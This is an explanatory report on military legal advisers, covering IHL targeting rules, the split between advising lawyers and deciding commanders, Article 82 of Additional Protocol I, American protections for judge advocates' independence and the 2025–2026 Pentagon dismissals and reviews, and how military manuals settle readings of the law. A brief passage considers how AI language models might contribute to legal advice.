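# Military legal advisers and the place of AI beside them

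## What a military legal adviser does

A military legal adviser is a lawyer, in uniform or civilian, who advises a commander on international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Lawyers also call it the law of war or the law of armed conflict. It applies equally to all sides, whoever started the fighting. A separate body of law, centred on the United Nations Charter, governs whether a state may go to war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that initiated the original Geneva Conventions. Its *What Is International Humanitarian Law?* traces the rules mainly to treaties, chiefly the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols, and to customary law, the general practice that states accept as law.

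Until the Second World War, states mostly relied on manuals to instruct their forces in these rules. According to the ICRC's *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, the law then grew more complex and many states began to employ lawyers to explain it to commanders, which Additional Protocol I of 1977 made a treaty duty. In peacetime these advisers mostly support training, and some help to examine new weapons or negotiate treaties. In war they give opinions on current and planned operations. Much of the public evidence about them comes from the United States, where uniformed lawyers have the title of judge advocate. Americans often call them JAGs, after the Judge Advocate General, the top military lawyer of the Army, Navy or Air Force.

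### The rules on attacks

A lawyer who reviews a proposed attack works mainly with four rules. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* records all four as customary law in both wars between states and conflicts involving armed groups.

An object is a military objective, and so open to attack, only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A power station that supplies a barracks, an example from the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026), can meet both conditions, but this does not make the rest of the national grid a target.

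The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. A pilot may bomb an enemy tank column but not a line of refugees on the same road. Civilians may be targeted only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Levelling an occupied apartment block to destroy one parked army truck would break this rule. The test concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the actual death toll does not settle whether the attack was lawful.

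Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing weapons and tactics with care, giving warning where circumstances permit, and calling off an attack once it is clear that the attack would break the other rules. If a night raid on an arms factory would achieve as much as a raid at noon, when the civilian shift is inside, the commander should attack at night. The duty covers what is feasible, meaning what is possible in practice given the military and humanitarian circumstances.

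These rules apply together. Incidental harm to civilians can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive, as the ICRC notes in the report of an expert meeting. The power station's link to the barracks may make it a military objective, but it may also power a hospital and the pumps that supply a town with water. The lawyer has to count the foreseeable loss of those services as civilian harm, and then ask whether cutting a single line to the barracks would be enough.

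Whether a building houses a command post is largely a question of fact that better intelligence can answer. Proportionality is harder to judge because it requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage, with no common unit and no permitted ratio. Two careful lawyers can therefore agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether the attack is proportionate.

### Who advises and who decides

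American military lawyers sum up their role as "JAGs advise; commanders decide". *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (West, 2026) gives two examples. Judge advocates advise on the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when and how it may use force and may be stricter than the law, but commanders decide what those orders permit. Judge advocates also advise on whether a proposed strike is lawful, and commanders decide whether and how to carry it out. Under the ICRC's general guidance to states, legal advisers likewise "do not replace military commanders", who keep both the leading role and the accountability.

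A commander who follows bad legal advice remains answerable for the result. In the primer *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates*, four former senior officials and judges (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025) base this on the American doctrine of command, under which commanders answer for everything their unit does or fails to do, regardless of legal advice. They find the same idea in the IHL principle of command responsibility. According to the ICRC, every member of an armed force, whatever their rank, has a personal duty to comply with the law, and commanders must also make sure that others comply. If a lawyer's approval could remove that duty, commanders could shift the blame for their orders to someone who commands nobody. There is also a practical reason, since half of the proportionality test is military advantage, and commanders have the professional expertise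 to judge it.

Subordinates have their own duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders. Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) traces this duty to both US military law and customary IHL. In an American court-martial, obedience is no defence if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known the order was unlawful. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, gives the killing of unarmed prisoners as the example. However, a second Lawfare article notes that US military law contains no exact definition of an unlawful order and no criminal penalty for merely failing to disobey one.

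Military legal advisers are needed for cases less clear-cut than an order to shoot prisoners, which anyone can recognise as illegal. In those cases, the word "advise" can understate their influence. Phil Breedlove, a retired US general and former NATO commander quoted by Baker and colleagues, describes a commander in the middle of an operation turning to look at the lawyer, whose opinion "either enables the commander, or suggests caution". The commander then decides on the basis of that opinion.

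Sources disagree about how much choice the commander has at that point. Baker and colleagues add a qualification to the slogan that people often omit: commanders decide "as between lawfully available options". On this view, the lawyer's advice has two parts: a statement of what the law requires, which limits the commander's choices, and prudential advice about the lawful options, which the commander may reject. *The Evolution of Legal Counsel for Operational Commanders* (Tobias, 2024), an opinion essay by a junior US Coast Guard officer, treats all legal advice as something to weigh and praises past commanders for whom "operational imperatives outweighed legal costs".

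One of Tobias's cases is the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*, which a British submarine sank in 1982 outside the exclusion zone that Britain had declared around the Falkland Islands. The case is weak support for the argument because an enemy warship is ordinarily a military objective inside or outside such a zone. The sinking looks more like a departure from a declared policy than a decision to break the law in order to win. The narrower reading in Baker and colleagues also fits better with the commander's own duty to obey IHL. Even on that reading, a commander and a lawyer may disagree about which options are lawful.

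The adviser's work starts well before anyone proposes a particular strike. The U.S. Army's manual for its lawyers, *Legal Support to Operations* (2023), has legal staff take part in planning, help to write the rules of engagement and the list of sites that the force must not strike, and review sections of the operation order, including those on targeting, detention and deception. U.S. Air Force doctrine likewise has the judge advocate advise the commander on whether each proposed course of action is lawful. The adviser therefore helps to produce a workable plan as a member of the staff, and also gives independent advice on that plan. The Army manual acknowledges that its lawyers have to balance these two roles.

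### The chain of command and the technical chain

The chain of command for American military operations runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, then to the combatant commanders, who head the eleven joint commands, and on to the units below them. A brigade's lawyer serves on the brigade commander's staff and advises the commander directly.

The same lawyer also belongs to a technical chain that leads to more senior lawyers. The staff judge advocate, who is the senior judge advocate on the higher commander's staff, gives the brigade lawyer guidance on points of law. Federal law entitles the legal officers of each command to communicate directly with their counterparts above and below, and with the Judge Advocate General. The U.S. Army manual suggests that a brigade lawyer may need guidance from above when, for example, the rules of engagement need clarifying or the lawyer is considering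 an opinion that contradicts one from the higher legal office. The brigade lawyer can therefore refer a legal question to a more experienced lawyer, while the commander still makes the decision on the attack.

The technical chain is looser than the chain of command. Staff judge advocates, for example, normally lack the formal authority to set training requirements for the lawyers of a brigade headquarters. The chain can also break in a large war, when headquarters are moving and networks are under attack. The Army's planners expect that junior lawyers may then have to work at a distance from their seniors, and the planners tell legal offices to keep reference material on paper or offline.

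The Judge Advocates General direct the lawyers of their services, but they sit in the administrative chain of command, which recruits, trains and equips the force. According to Baker and colleagues, they do not give operational advice to commanders in the field. The judge advocates on those commanders' own staffs do that.

Reporting lines differ between states, and the ICRC describes two arrangements. Some advisers answer only to the commander of the unit or headquarters they are attached to. Others serve directly under that commander but take overall direction from the defence ministry's legal department, which resembles the two chains in the American system.

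### Operational lawyers and courtroom lawyers

Much of military lawyers' work has little to do with attacks. American judge advocates draft wills for soldiers, review contracts, handle environmental and labour law, and run the military's criminal courts. An operational lawyer advises on a planned act, and the commander makes the decision. A military prosecutor tries to prove that a service member committed an offence, and a military judge presides over the trial. Defence counsel represent the accused, and in the Army they have their own hierarchy, which evaluates them independently of the staff judge advocate's office. Although these roles are separate, an Army judge advocate can practise in any of the corps' fields.

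Baker and colleagues count about 5,000 judge advocates on active duty in an American force of 1.31 million, or about one for every 260 service members. Only some of them advise on operations. The Department of the Air Force's *Report on the State of Military Justice for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) lists about 1,235 active-duty judge advocates in that department. It also lists more than 500 legal personnel, not all of them judge advocates, in specialised criminal justice roles.

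The figure of 5,000 dates from August 2025 and may no longer hold. That month, West reports, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth authorised assigning up to 600 judge advocates, or 12% of the active-duty total, as temporary immigration judges. In March 2026 Hegseth ordered each service to review which legal work should stay with judge advocates and which should go to civilian lawyers, and gave the services six months after the review to make the changes. He said duplicated legal offices were keeping judge advocates from advising commanders "in the fight" (Stars and Stripes, 2026). An expert in Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026) warned that the services could use the review to shrink the corps considerably.

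### Language models

A language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Further training, often on sample answers and people's ratings, makes it useful for answering questions and drafting documents. Given a rule of IHL and a description of a planned attack, it can write a legal opinion with reasons. The opinion may read well and still be wrong, and it depends on the facts the user supplies. Software that proposes targets typically processes data such as drone video, satellite images or intercepted signals, and outputs candidates, such as a vehicle at a certain place that is probably a rocket launcher. It can misidentify the vehicle, while a language model that gives legal advice can also get the rule wrong. Developers can combine the two in one product, but whether an attack is lawful remains a separate question from what the sensors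 have picked up.

The ICRC accepts that commanders may use AI tools for tasks such as estimating collateral damage, provided that they treat the results as information and not as legal assessments. The people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge its lawfulness themselves. A language model makes this distinction harder to apply, because its output can take the form of a legal assessment, with citations and a conclusion. But a human lawyer's opinion takes that form too, and the commander remains responsible after reading it. The ICRC's position therefore rules out letting a machine make the decision, but leaves open how a machine might contribute to the advice. An AI system that can read the law might advise the commander alongside the lawyer, defer to the lawyer's ruling, or check that ruling for mistakes.

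## Providing legal advisers and protecting their independence

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to make sure that commanders can get legal advice on IHL. It does not protect advisers from losing their jobs for giving unwelcome advice, so any such protection has to come from a state's own law and practice. In the United States it comes largely from federal statutes. In early 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth dismissed the senior lawyers whose advice those statutes protect.

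### What Article 82 requires

The first version, Article 71 of the ICRC's *Draft Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of August 12, 1949* (1973), was stricter and would have required states to employ qualified lawyers in their armed forces. In its commentary on the draft, the ICRC explains that many violations come from ignorance of the rules, which lawyers attached to the forces could correct. The government experts it had consulted warmly welcomed the idea. A diplomatic conference worked on the text from 1974 and adopted the Protocol in June 1977, according to the Library of Congress's introduction to Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann's *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* (1987). By then the provision had changed in several ways, most of which gave states more discretion.

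| Point | 1973 draft | Final text of 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | States party to the Protocol | States party, and also the parties to a conflict while it lasts |
| Basic duty | "Employ" advisers in the armed forces | Ensure that advisers "are available, when necessary" |
| Qualifications | Advisers must be "qualified" | No requirement |
| Who receives advice | Military commanders | Military commanders "at the appropriate level" |
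| Training of troops | Advisers ensure that it takes place | Advisers counsel commanders on it |

States party have a duty to provide legal advisers "at all times", including in peacetime, so they cannot wait for a war to find them. The parties to a conflict have this duty only while the conflict lasts. The ICRC reads "the parties to a conflict" as covering national liberation movements.

The change from "employ" to "available" lets a state rely on lawyers outside its armed forces, such as civilians in the defence ministry, and on lawyers who are not with the commander when needed. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict* (2021) that headquarters can now send legal advice to subordinate units with hardly any delay. This requires a working communications network.

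The article does not specify who decides when advice is "necessary". If the commander decides, a confident one may seldom find a lawyer necessary. The ICRC rules out reading the article to mean that a state could decide it never needs lawyers, because the flexible wording "in no way alters the obligation to create the post", but a state could still create the post and make little use of it.

Each state also decides what the "appropriate level" of command is. Some states appoint advisers at nearly every level, others only at higher headquarters and military academies, and a few call on them only when needed. In land warfare, advisers once usually served at the headquarters of a division, a formation of perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 troops. Dinstein sees a growing tendency to post them to brigades, and even to smaller units that operate on their own. In air and naval campaigns, advisers usually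 serve at a central command for the whole theatre.

Article 82 limits the subject of the advice to the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol itself, but Dinstein notes that in practice advisers cover the whole law of war. A commander who wants to lay booby traps, for instance, needs advice on a separate weapons treaty.

The negotiators moved responsibility for training from the legal adviser to the commander. The draft would have required advisers to ensure that troops received proper instruction, but the final text only has them advise commanders on it. This fits Article 87 of the Protocol, which requires commanders to make sure their troops know their obligations.

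Article 82 lost the word "qualified", but the ICRC reads it together with Article 6, on the training of qualified personnel, and concludes that states must still train competent people. A law degree alone would hardly be enough, since few law graduates know this field well. Article 82 also does not define a legal adviser, which leaves some room for argument over whether an AI system could ever count as one.

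### What the article leaves out

Article 82 places its duty on the state, not on the individual commander. If a brigade commander orders the shelling of a village without consulting the brigade's lawyer, the commander may have broken the rules on precautions or proportionality, but the state has still complied with Article 82 because the lawyer was available. The article also does not require commanders to follow the advice they receive, or anyone to record it.

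National rules can fill some of these gaps. *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* (Richard, 2019) quotes the American joint targeting manual of 2013, under which the staff judge advocate "must be immediately available and should be consulted" at all levels of command. "Should" is weaker than "must", but it creates an expectation that commanders will consult their advisers, which Article 82 does not. Dinstein adds that advisers must be able to warn commanders without being asked, and so need access to them. He also holds that a commander convicted of a war crime after rejecting legal advice should expect the refusal to count as an aggravating circumstance at sentencing.

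The most serious omission is independence, because bad advice may have legal consequences of its own. In the Lieber Institute article, Dinstein considers a commander who attacks a civilian building after a lawyer wrongly called it a military objective. War crimes require intent, so he argues that a court cannot convict the commander if the commander acted in good faith and the advice was not manifestly wrong. The lawyer could face charges as an accomplice. This can be consistent with the American doctrine that commanders answer for their decisions regardless of legal advice, because a commander can be professionally accountable for a mistake that is not a crime. But if Dinstein is right, a lawyer's approval gives commanders some protection from prosecution, and therefore a reason to want agreeable lawyers.

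### Custom, civil wars and the United States

Additional Protocol I applies to international armed conflicts. The ICRC's 1973 draft of a companion protocol on civil wars had an article on spreading knowledge of the rules but none on legal advisers. For a government fighting rebels, the duty to provide legal advisers therefore rests on customary law. Rule 141 of the ICRC's study of customary IHL applies this duty to both kinds of conflict, and to states that never joined the Protocol.

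The customary rule covers states only. The ICRC finds no practice or explicit treaty obligation requiring armed groups to have lawyers. It adds that the lack of a lawyer cannot justify a violation by any party, so a rebel commander must apply the same rule of proportionality as a general with a legal staff.

The United States is an important test of the customary claim because it stayed out of the treaty. It signed the Protocol in 1977, but ten years later President Reagan called it "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed" and declined to ratify it. Richard, an Air Force lawyer, collected the government's statements on each article, and those on Article 82 are favorable. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, said the United States supported the principle of making legal advisers available. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, called the article a measure to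 encourage compliance.

The Pentagon's own lawyers were more careful, judging Article 82 "supportable for inclusion in customary law through state practice". They used the stronger phrase "already part of customary international law" for the Protocol's ban on rape and indecent assault of women. They seem to have regarded the duty to provide advisers as a good candidate for custom but not yet as settled law. The Pentagon's current *Law of War Manual* treats Article 82 as consistent with longstanding American practice, which also falls short of accepting the practice as law, as custom requires. This evidence supports little more than Dinstein's summary that the United States "does not dissent".

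American policy nevertheless requires more than the treaty. The head of each Pentagon component must make qualified legal advisers available at all levels of command, during exercises and operations. The policy includes the word "qualified", which the treaty's negotiators removed, and omits the limit to an "appropriate" level that they added. But because it is a departmental policy, a Secretary of Defense can change it without asking Congress.

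### How states arrange the post

States may appoint civilians or officers as legal advisers. The United States uses uniformed judge advocates for operational advice, and Britain commissions lawyers as officers in the Army Legal Services and its counterparts in the other services. Germany employs civilian lawyers and puts them in uniform for deployments abroad. A civilian is outside the ranks and does not depend on officers for promotion. An officer is easier to take into the field and may know more about the weapons and plans. Dinstein thinks that either kind needs enough seniority to do the job, and that lawyers in uniform must be "somewhat detached from the straight chain of command".

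Canada has put that detachment into its military regulations. Its legal officers belong to the office of the Judge Advocate General, and only officers who are lawyers can command them in their legal duties. A Canadian general can therefore ask for a legal opinion but cannot dictate its conclusion.

Israel goes further in practice. Its military lawyers can in effect veto a commander's decision, which Dinstein calls unique. The Winograd Commission, Israel's official inquiry into the 2006 war with Hezbollah, questioned whether lawyers should be present in combat at all. It concluded that commanders in battle should concentrate on fighting and not spend crucial time on legal consultations. Dinstein replies that the lawyers sit at the headquarters of large formations, not with small units under fire. Those headquarters hold staff discussions all the time, and he sees no logic in excluding only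 the lawyer. He adds that commanders often ask for the advice themselves, because they would rather pause briefly than face a long prosecution. His reply is persuasive for planned operations at large headquarters, but weaker for the brigades and smaller units to which, by his own account, more states are now sending lawyers.

Who writes the lawyer's performance report also affects independence, because promotion depends on it. A lawyer rated by the commander has a personal reason to avoid saying no. Having a senior lawyer write the report reduces this pressure but gives the senior lawyer more influence over the advice. *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), a memo Hegseth signed for the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), moves American practice towards the senior lawyers. It requires rating chains, the people who successively write and review these reports,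 to reflect the control that the Judge Advocates General or the civilian general counsels have over all legal work. The memo does not specify who signs a brigade lawyer's report. Stronger control by senior lawyers could shield that lawyer from the brigade commander, but it would also make the lawyer more dependent on a few senior people whom the political leadership can replace.

### American statutes on independent advice

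The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2005, which became law in October 2004, forbids any officer or employee of the Department of Defense to interfere with a Judge Advocate General's ability to give independent legal advice to the civilian secretary and the military chief of the service. It gives the same protection to judge advocates who serve with military units and advise their commanders. Baker and colleagues list parallel provisions for the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, and for the senior lawyer of the Marine Corps. Another section of the US Code protects the Legal Counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer.

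By statute, a board of officers selects each Judge Advocate General through the same process that the services use for other generals and admirals, which gives the military profession some say in who leads its lawyers. The president then nominates the officer, and the Senate confirms the nomination. Each military department also has a general counsel, a civilian lawyer whom the president chooses and the Senate confirms without any such board.

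The statutes protect a lawyer's advice but not the lawyer's tenure. A secretary who orders a lawyer to change an opinion plainly breaks the law, but the wording does not settle whether dismissing a lawyer because of earlier advice counts as interference. The successor is still formally free to advise, but knows what happened to the previous lawyer.

General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate that he would respect uniformed lawyers' independence to give their best advice "free from inappropriate influence and reprisal". Earl Matthews, the Pentagon's general counsel, acknowledged that no Pentagon official may interfere with that advice and promised full compliance with the law.

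### Dismissals and reassignments

Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force in February 2025, within weeks of taking office. Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026) reports that he called them "roadblocks" to a president's orders. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer in a group of former judge advocates critical of the administration, took this to mean that law and lawyers should have little influence over military operations. Lepper does not cite a lawyer who changed an opinion as a result. But Hegseth's explanation was that the lawyers stood in the way of orders, not that their work was poor, so their successors have an obvious reason to hesitate before objecting.

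Major General Christopher Eason, the successor Hegseth chose for the Air Force, had served in the Oklahoma National Guard. According to Savage (2026), in *Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions*, every earlier holder of the post had instead risen as an active-duty judge advocate.

The Pentagon then began lending military lawyers to the Justice Department. It authorised roughly 600 assignments, but reports differ on how many took place. Ioanes (2026), in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, says roughly 600 lawyers served as immigration judges or as special assistant US attorneys, who prosecute cases in federal court. Novelly (2026), in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*, says only "dozens" moved to such jobs. The most likely explanation is that far fewer lawyers moved than the Pentagon had authorised.

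In February 2026, a court held in contempt an Army lawyer serving as a federal prosecutor, after a man left immigration custody without his identity documents. In March, a group of former judge advocates told a federal court in Minnesota that using military lawyers to prosecute civilians in cases with little connection to the military harmed readiness and drew the armed forces into civilian law enforcement.

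Members of Congress disagreed about assigning military lawyers to civilian jobs. In June 2026 a House panel rejected a limit on the assignments. *House panel rejects bid to keep military lawyers focused on military work* (Novelly, 2026) describes a split between those who thought the assignments served homeland security and those who thought they pulled lawyers away from their core mission. The same month, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed that the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, investigate the practice. *Congress wants answers on Pentagon's use of military lawyers in civilian jobs* (Novelly, 2026) reports on a bipartisan provision that would have the agency examine the effects on readiness and morale.

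Lending out lawyers does not by itself breach the duty in Article 82 or its customary equivalent. The duty is to have advisers available when commanders need them, and it sets no required number. It would be breached only if commanders needed a legal adviser and could not get one, and the reports contain no such case.

### The reviews of 2026

Hegseth justified the March 2026 review on grounds of efficiency. His memo of 11 March cites duplication, unclear lines of responsibility, and judge advocates occupied with work that civilians could do. *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (Olay, 2026), published by the Pentagon's news service, summarises a video in which he said commanders need "agile, independent, dead-on legal advice that enables decisive action". He added that everything in the review had to meet the single standard of making the force more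 lethal.

The memo recommends that judge advocates keep military justice, military personnel law and operational law, including the law of armed conflict. General counsels would take business law, most contracts, civilian personnel, real estate and litigation in federal courts. Each side would issue "dispositive" opinions (ones that settle a question) in its own field, in coordination with the other side. Any recommendation from the services must preserve the independence that the statutes guarantee. The memo could also lead to higher rank for the Judge Advocates General and the Chairman's legal adviser.

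On paper, the March review leaves advice on attacks with uniformed lawyers and may strengthen their position. Critics doubt that it will work this way in practice. An unnamed Pentagon legal official told Defense One that the real aim was probably to reduce accountability and to move decisions to the general counsels, who as political appointees would be more responsive to the leadership. The recommended split does not support this claim for the law of war, but the memo allows the secretary of each military department to depart from the split after consulting the senior lawyers, so the fear has some basis. The timing added to the suspicion, because the United States was at war with Iran and investigators were examining an airstrike that had killed 175 people at an Iranian elementary school.

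Aaron Brynildson, a former judge advocate who now teaches law, agreed with the complaint that military lawyers sometimes do work better suited to civilians. He hoped the services would keep up the number of military lawyers and place them closer to commanders. Lepper called Hegseth's message hypocritical because Hegseth was lending the same lawyers to the Justice Department. A plan to hand work to civilians is also hard to carry out while the civilian staff is shrinking. The Navy's legal corps had about 1,030 judge advocates in November 2025, slightly more than a year earlier, but its civilian staff had fallen from about 700 to about 550. The Air Force's civilian legal staff had also fallen, from 1,022 to 996.

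A second memo, dated 8 May 2026, set up a standing panel under Matthews to review the whole military legal system. Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* reports that the panel will send Hegseth recommendations as it completes them instead of producing a single final report. Its subjects include training, organisation, culture and advice to commanders. Hegseth wrote that the review was "not about diminishing the essential role" of the department's lawyers and that a more sustained examination would restore trust across the force.

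Lepper objected that Hegseth had already gutted a panel that Congress created to oversee the military's lawyers and was now replacing it with his own. The change matters for the lawyers' independence because the new panel answers to the official whose orders they may have to question. Lepper also said that serving lawyers, whom he did not name, had told him nobody was asking for their views on the legal basis for the Iran war or for the strikes on suspected drug boats. If this second-hand account is accurate, the law on interference offers little help, because a department can decline to consult its lawyers without interfering with their advice.

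### Departures and withdrawn opinions

In July 2026 Rutledge of ProPublica reported that Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was retiring nearly a year before his term ended. Widmar gave personal reasons, saying the post had kept him apart from his wife for two years. Caine praised Widmar's legal advice and his understanding of the duty "to always speak truth to power". Military experts found the departure worrying because it was one of a run of early exits by senior officers, several with little explanation. Nothing in the report contradicts Widmar's explanation, so his retirement is poor evidence of pressure on lawyers, but it gives the current leadership another senior legal post to fill.

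Effective 1 September 2026, Eason withdrew all earlier policy memos and advisory opinions of the Air Force's Judge Advocates General, going back 55 years. Under an internal notice of 8 October, Air Force lawyers "must not cite, rely upon, or apply" the opinions in advice to commanders, and could use them only for history and background. Publicly, an Air Force spokesman told Savage that the opinions had only lost their force as binding precedent, because many rested on outdated regulations, and that lawyers could still use them as "persuasive analytical authority". The two statements conflict, since a lawyer who may not cite or rely on an opinion can hardly use it to persuade a commander.

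The practical effect on the law of war may be small. People familiar with the opinions told Savage that most of them answered questions from the field about matters such as promotions, discharges and religious accommodation, and that nobody had regarded them as binding on later cases. The Air Force had published none since 2021. Even so, a junior lawyer who wants to give a commander unwelcome advice can no longer cite a predecessor's signed opinion as authority.

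The results of the two reviews remain largely unknown. At least one service sent the Pentagon its plan for dividing legal work in the spring of 2026, but a spokesperson declined to describe any findings from the March review. On 4 November 2026, nearly two months after the March memo's deadline for completing the changes, the Pentagon published Semblen's news item *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026), whose title still described a review as forthcoming.

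## How military lawyers fix their armed force's reading of the law

A legal adviser who assesses a proposed attack seldom works from the treaty text alone. Others have usually decided beforehand what the text means for that armed force. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, for example, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Suppose a patrol sees a man crossing a ridge at dusk with what could be a rifle or a spade. The treaty does not specify how much doubt the patrol must have before the rule protects him. If the slightest doubt were enough, soldiers could hardly ever fire at an enemy who was out of uniform, but if only serious doubt counted, they could fire on a fairly good guess.

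### From treaty phrase to working rule

A state's answer takes shape at several levels, from a general position down to advice on a single case.

| Level | What it settles | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Government position | How the state understands a treaty, and which rules it accepts as custom | The government, through its foreign, defence and justice ministries |
| Military manual | The force's general reading of each rule | The office that issues it, such as the Pentagon's general counsel or Canada's Chief of the Defence Staff |
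| Rules of engagement | How certain soldiers must be before they fire, and whose approval they need | Political leaders and senior commanders; junior commanders can normally only tighten them |
| Training | What soldiers do without stopping to ask | Military schools, training centres and commanders |
| Advice on the spot | How the rule applies to one set of facts | The legal adviser, subject to guidance from the technical chain |

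Charles Garraway, a former British Army lawyer, argued at a 2007 seminar in Oslo that these instructions should be consistent from the manual down to the card in a soldier's pocket (Hayashi, ed., 2023, *National Military Manuals on the Law of Armed Conflict*). In practice they can differ, partly because the rules of engagement mix law with policy. For example, a force may require a general's approval for any strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. IHL contains no such number, so the force can raise or drop it without changing its reading of the law.

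In *Violent, Vicious, and Fast*, a 2025 study of American military lawyers, Modirzadeh calls rules of engagement "an output, not a source". She thinks complaints about restrictive rules often hide a disagreement about the law itself. Baker and colleagues use "legal policy" to mean a lawyer's prudential advice, such as a warning that a lawful strike would look bad in the newspapers.

### How far a manual binds

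States differ on whether their manuals are binding. Germany issued its 1992 handbook as a binding service regulation. The Swiss manual of 2005 is also binding, and soldiers who breach it can face criminal charges. The American, British and Canadian manuals are guidance. The British one, published in 2004, has a disclaimer that it does not commit the government to any particular interpretation.

A manual's formal status is a poor guide to its influence, because lawyers who need an answer quickly will use whatever manual is available. Canada completed a draft manual in 1984 and never officially approved it, yet Hayashi's contributors report that lawyers used it widely inside and outside the country.

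A binding manual gives soldiers more certainty, but it can lead them to break international law if that law changes and the manual is not updated. Hayashi imagines a manual that permits soldiers to shoot in a situation where a newer customary rule requires them to make an arrest. A soldier who follows the manual obeys national law but may commit a war crime, though perhaps with a defence of mistake. Frequent revision would reduce the danger, but Germany was still reviewing its 1992 handbook fifteen years later.

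Governments also worry that others will quote their manuals against them. Courts and organisations use manuals as evidence of what states do and what they believe the law is. Garraway observed that some states have responded by classifying their manuals or adding disclaimers. This protects the government but puts its soldiers at some disadvantage, who in his view are entitled to know the standard by which it will judge them.

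### The doubtful person in two manuals

Britain settled its reading of Article 50 when it ratified the Protocol in 1998. It declared that the presumption applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information reasonably available at the time, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve the military situation. *The Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict Amendment 4* (2011) replaced the manual's footnote on doubtful persons with the words of these declarations. It also inserted "reasonably" before "available" in the paragraph on doubtful persons and in two others, so a commander has to consult only the information within reasonable reach.

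For the man on the ridge, a British officer would make whatever checks the patrol can, perhaps with a drone or a call to the neighbouring unit, and then ask whether the remaining doubt is substantial. On its wording alone, the amended manual protects buildings more firmly than people in cases of doubt. Soldiers must presume that a house or school is not in military use if there is doubt, and the UK government did not add the word "substantial" to that rule.

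The United States never joined the Protocol, so its position depends on what the Pentagon accepts as customary law. The first edition of the department's *Law of War Manual*, in June 2015, denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision reversed this, and commanders must now presume that a person is protected from attack unless the information available indicates a military objective. No new treaty or court ruling compelled the change, and a later general counsel could undo it with another revision.

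Modirzadeh collects the objections of several military lawyers. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, called the revision an "about-face" and warned that legal standards of proof would shift responsibility from commanders to lawyers. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts pointed out that most soldiers making the decision have no training in legal presumptions. Robert Lawless thought the presumption was tenable only if it became very weak in intense fighting, and noted that the revised text lets combatants "react immediately". If commanders adopt Lawless's reading, the American rule will differ little from the British one in a firefight, despite the reversal in its text.

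Lower levels of a force may also apply their own standards. American rules of engagement in recent wars often required "positive identification" of a target, which could be stricter than the law. Gail Curley and Paul Golden, two Army lawyers who ran exercises in Europe, wrote in 2018 that Air Force operators and lawyers sometimes refused to engage targets because this habit was so ingrained and they feared breaking the rules of engagement or the law itself. Curley and Golden had not yet worked out what threshold should replace it, or whether anything beyond "reasonable certainty" was necessary. During the exercises, the Pentagon's manual still denied any presumption of civilian status, so these crews were applying a stricter standard than their own department thought the law imposed.

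### Who outranks the uniformed lawyers

American law protects a judge advocate's freedom to give an opinion, but other offices can overrule that opinion. The general counsel of the Department of Defense, a civilian political appointee, is the department's chief legal officer by statute, and the general counsel's office issues the *Law of War Manual*. A judge advocate who thinks the 2023 presumption is mistaken can argue for another revision, but must treat the presumption as the department's position in the meantime.

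The State Department's Legal Adviser leads on interpreting treaties and on the legal positions the United States presents to other governments. The executive branch treats opinions of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel as binding, including its opinion on the strikes against suspected drug boats. Such an opinion overrides an uncontested reading in a military manual.

Uniformed lawyers can still argue for their view before the government takes a position. Baker and colleagues note that the Judge Advocates General take part in discussions between departments, including on the law of armed conflict and prisoners of war, and present American views to foreign militaries. Hegseth's memo of March 2026 would give them more influence over operational law within the Pentagon, but it could not place them above the Justice Department.

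Other governments divide the work differently. Germany consulted its ministries and foreign experts at length before issuing its handbook. Canada issued its 2001 manual under the authority of the Chief of the Defence Staff, without approval from other departments. A country's foreign ministry may therefore have helped write its manual or may never have endorsed it, which matters to anyone deciding which reading of the law an AI system should follow.

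Senior offices have time for only a few legal questions. Military lawyers answer most of the rest as they draft guidance, teach courses and advise staffs. Modirzadeh therefore thinks they have the most influence over how the law works in American wars.

### Preparing the law for a large war

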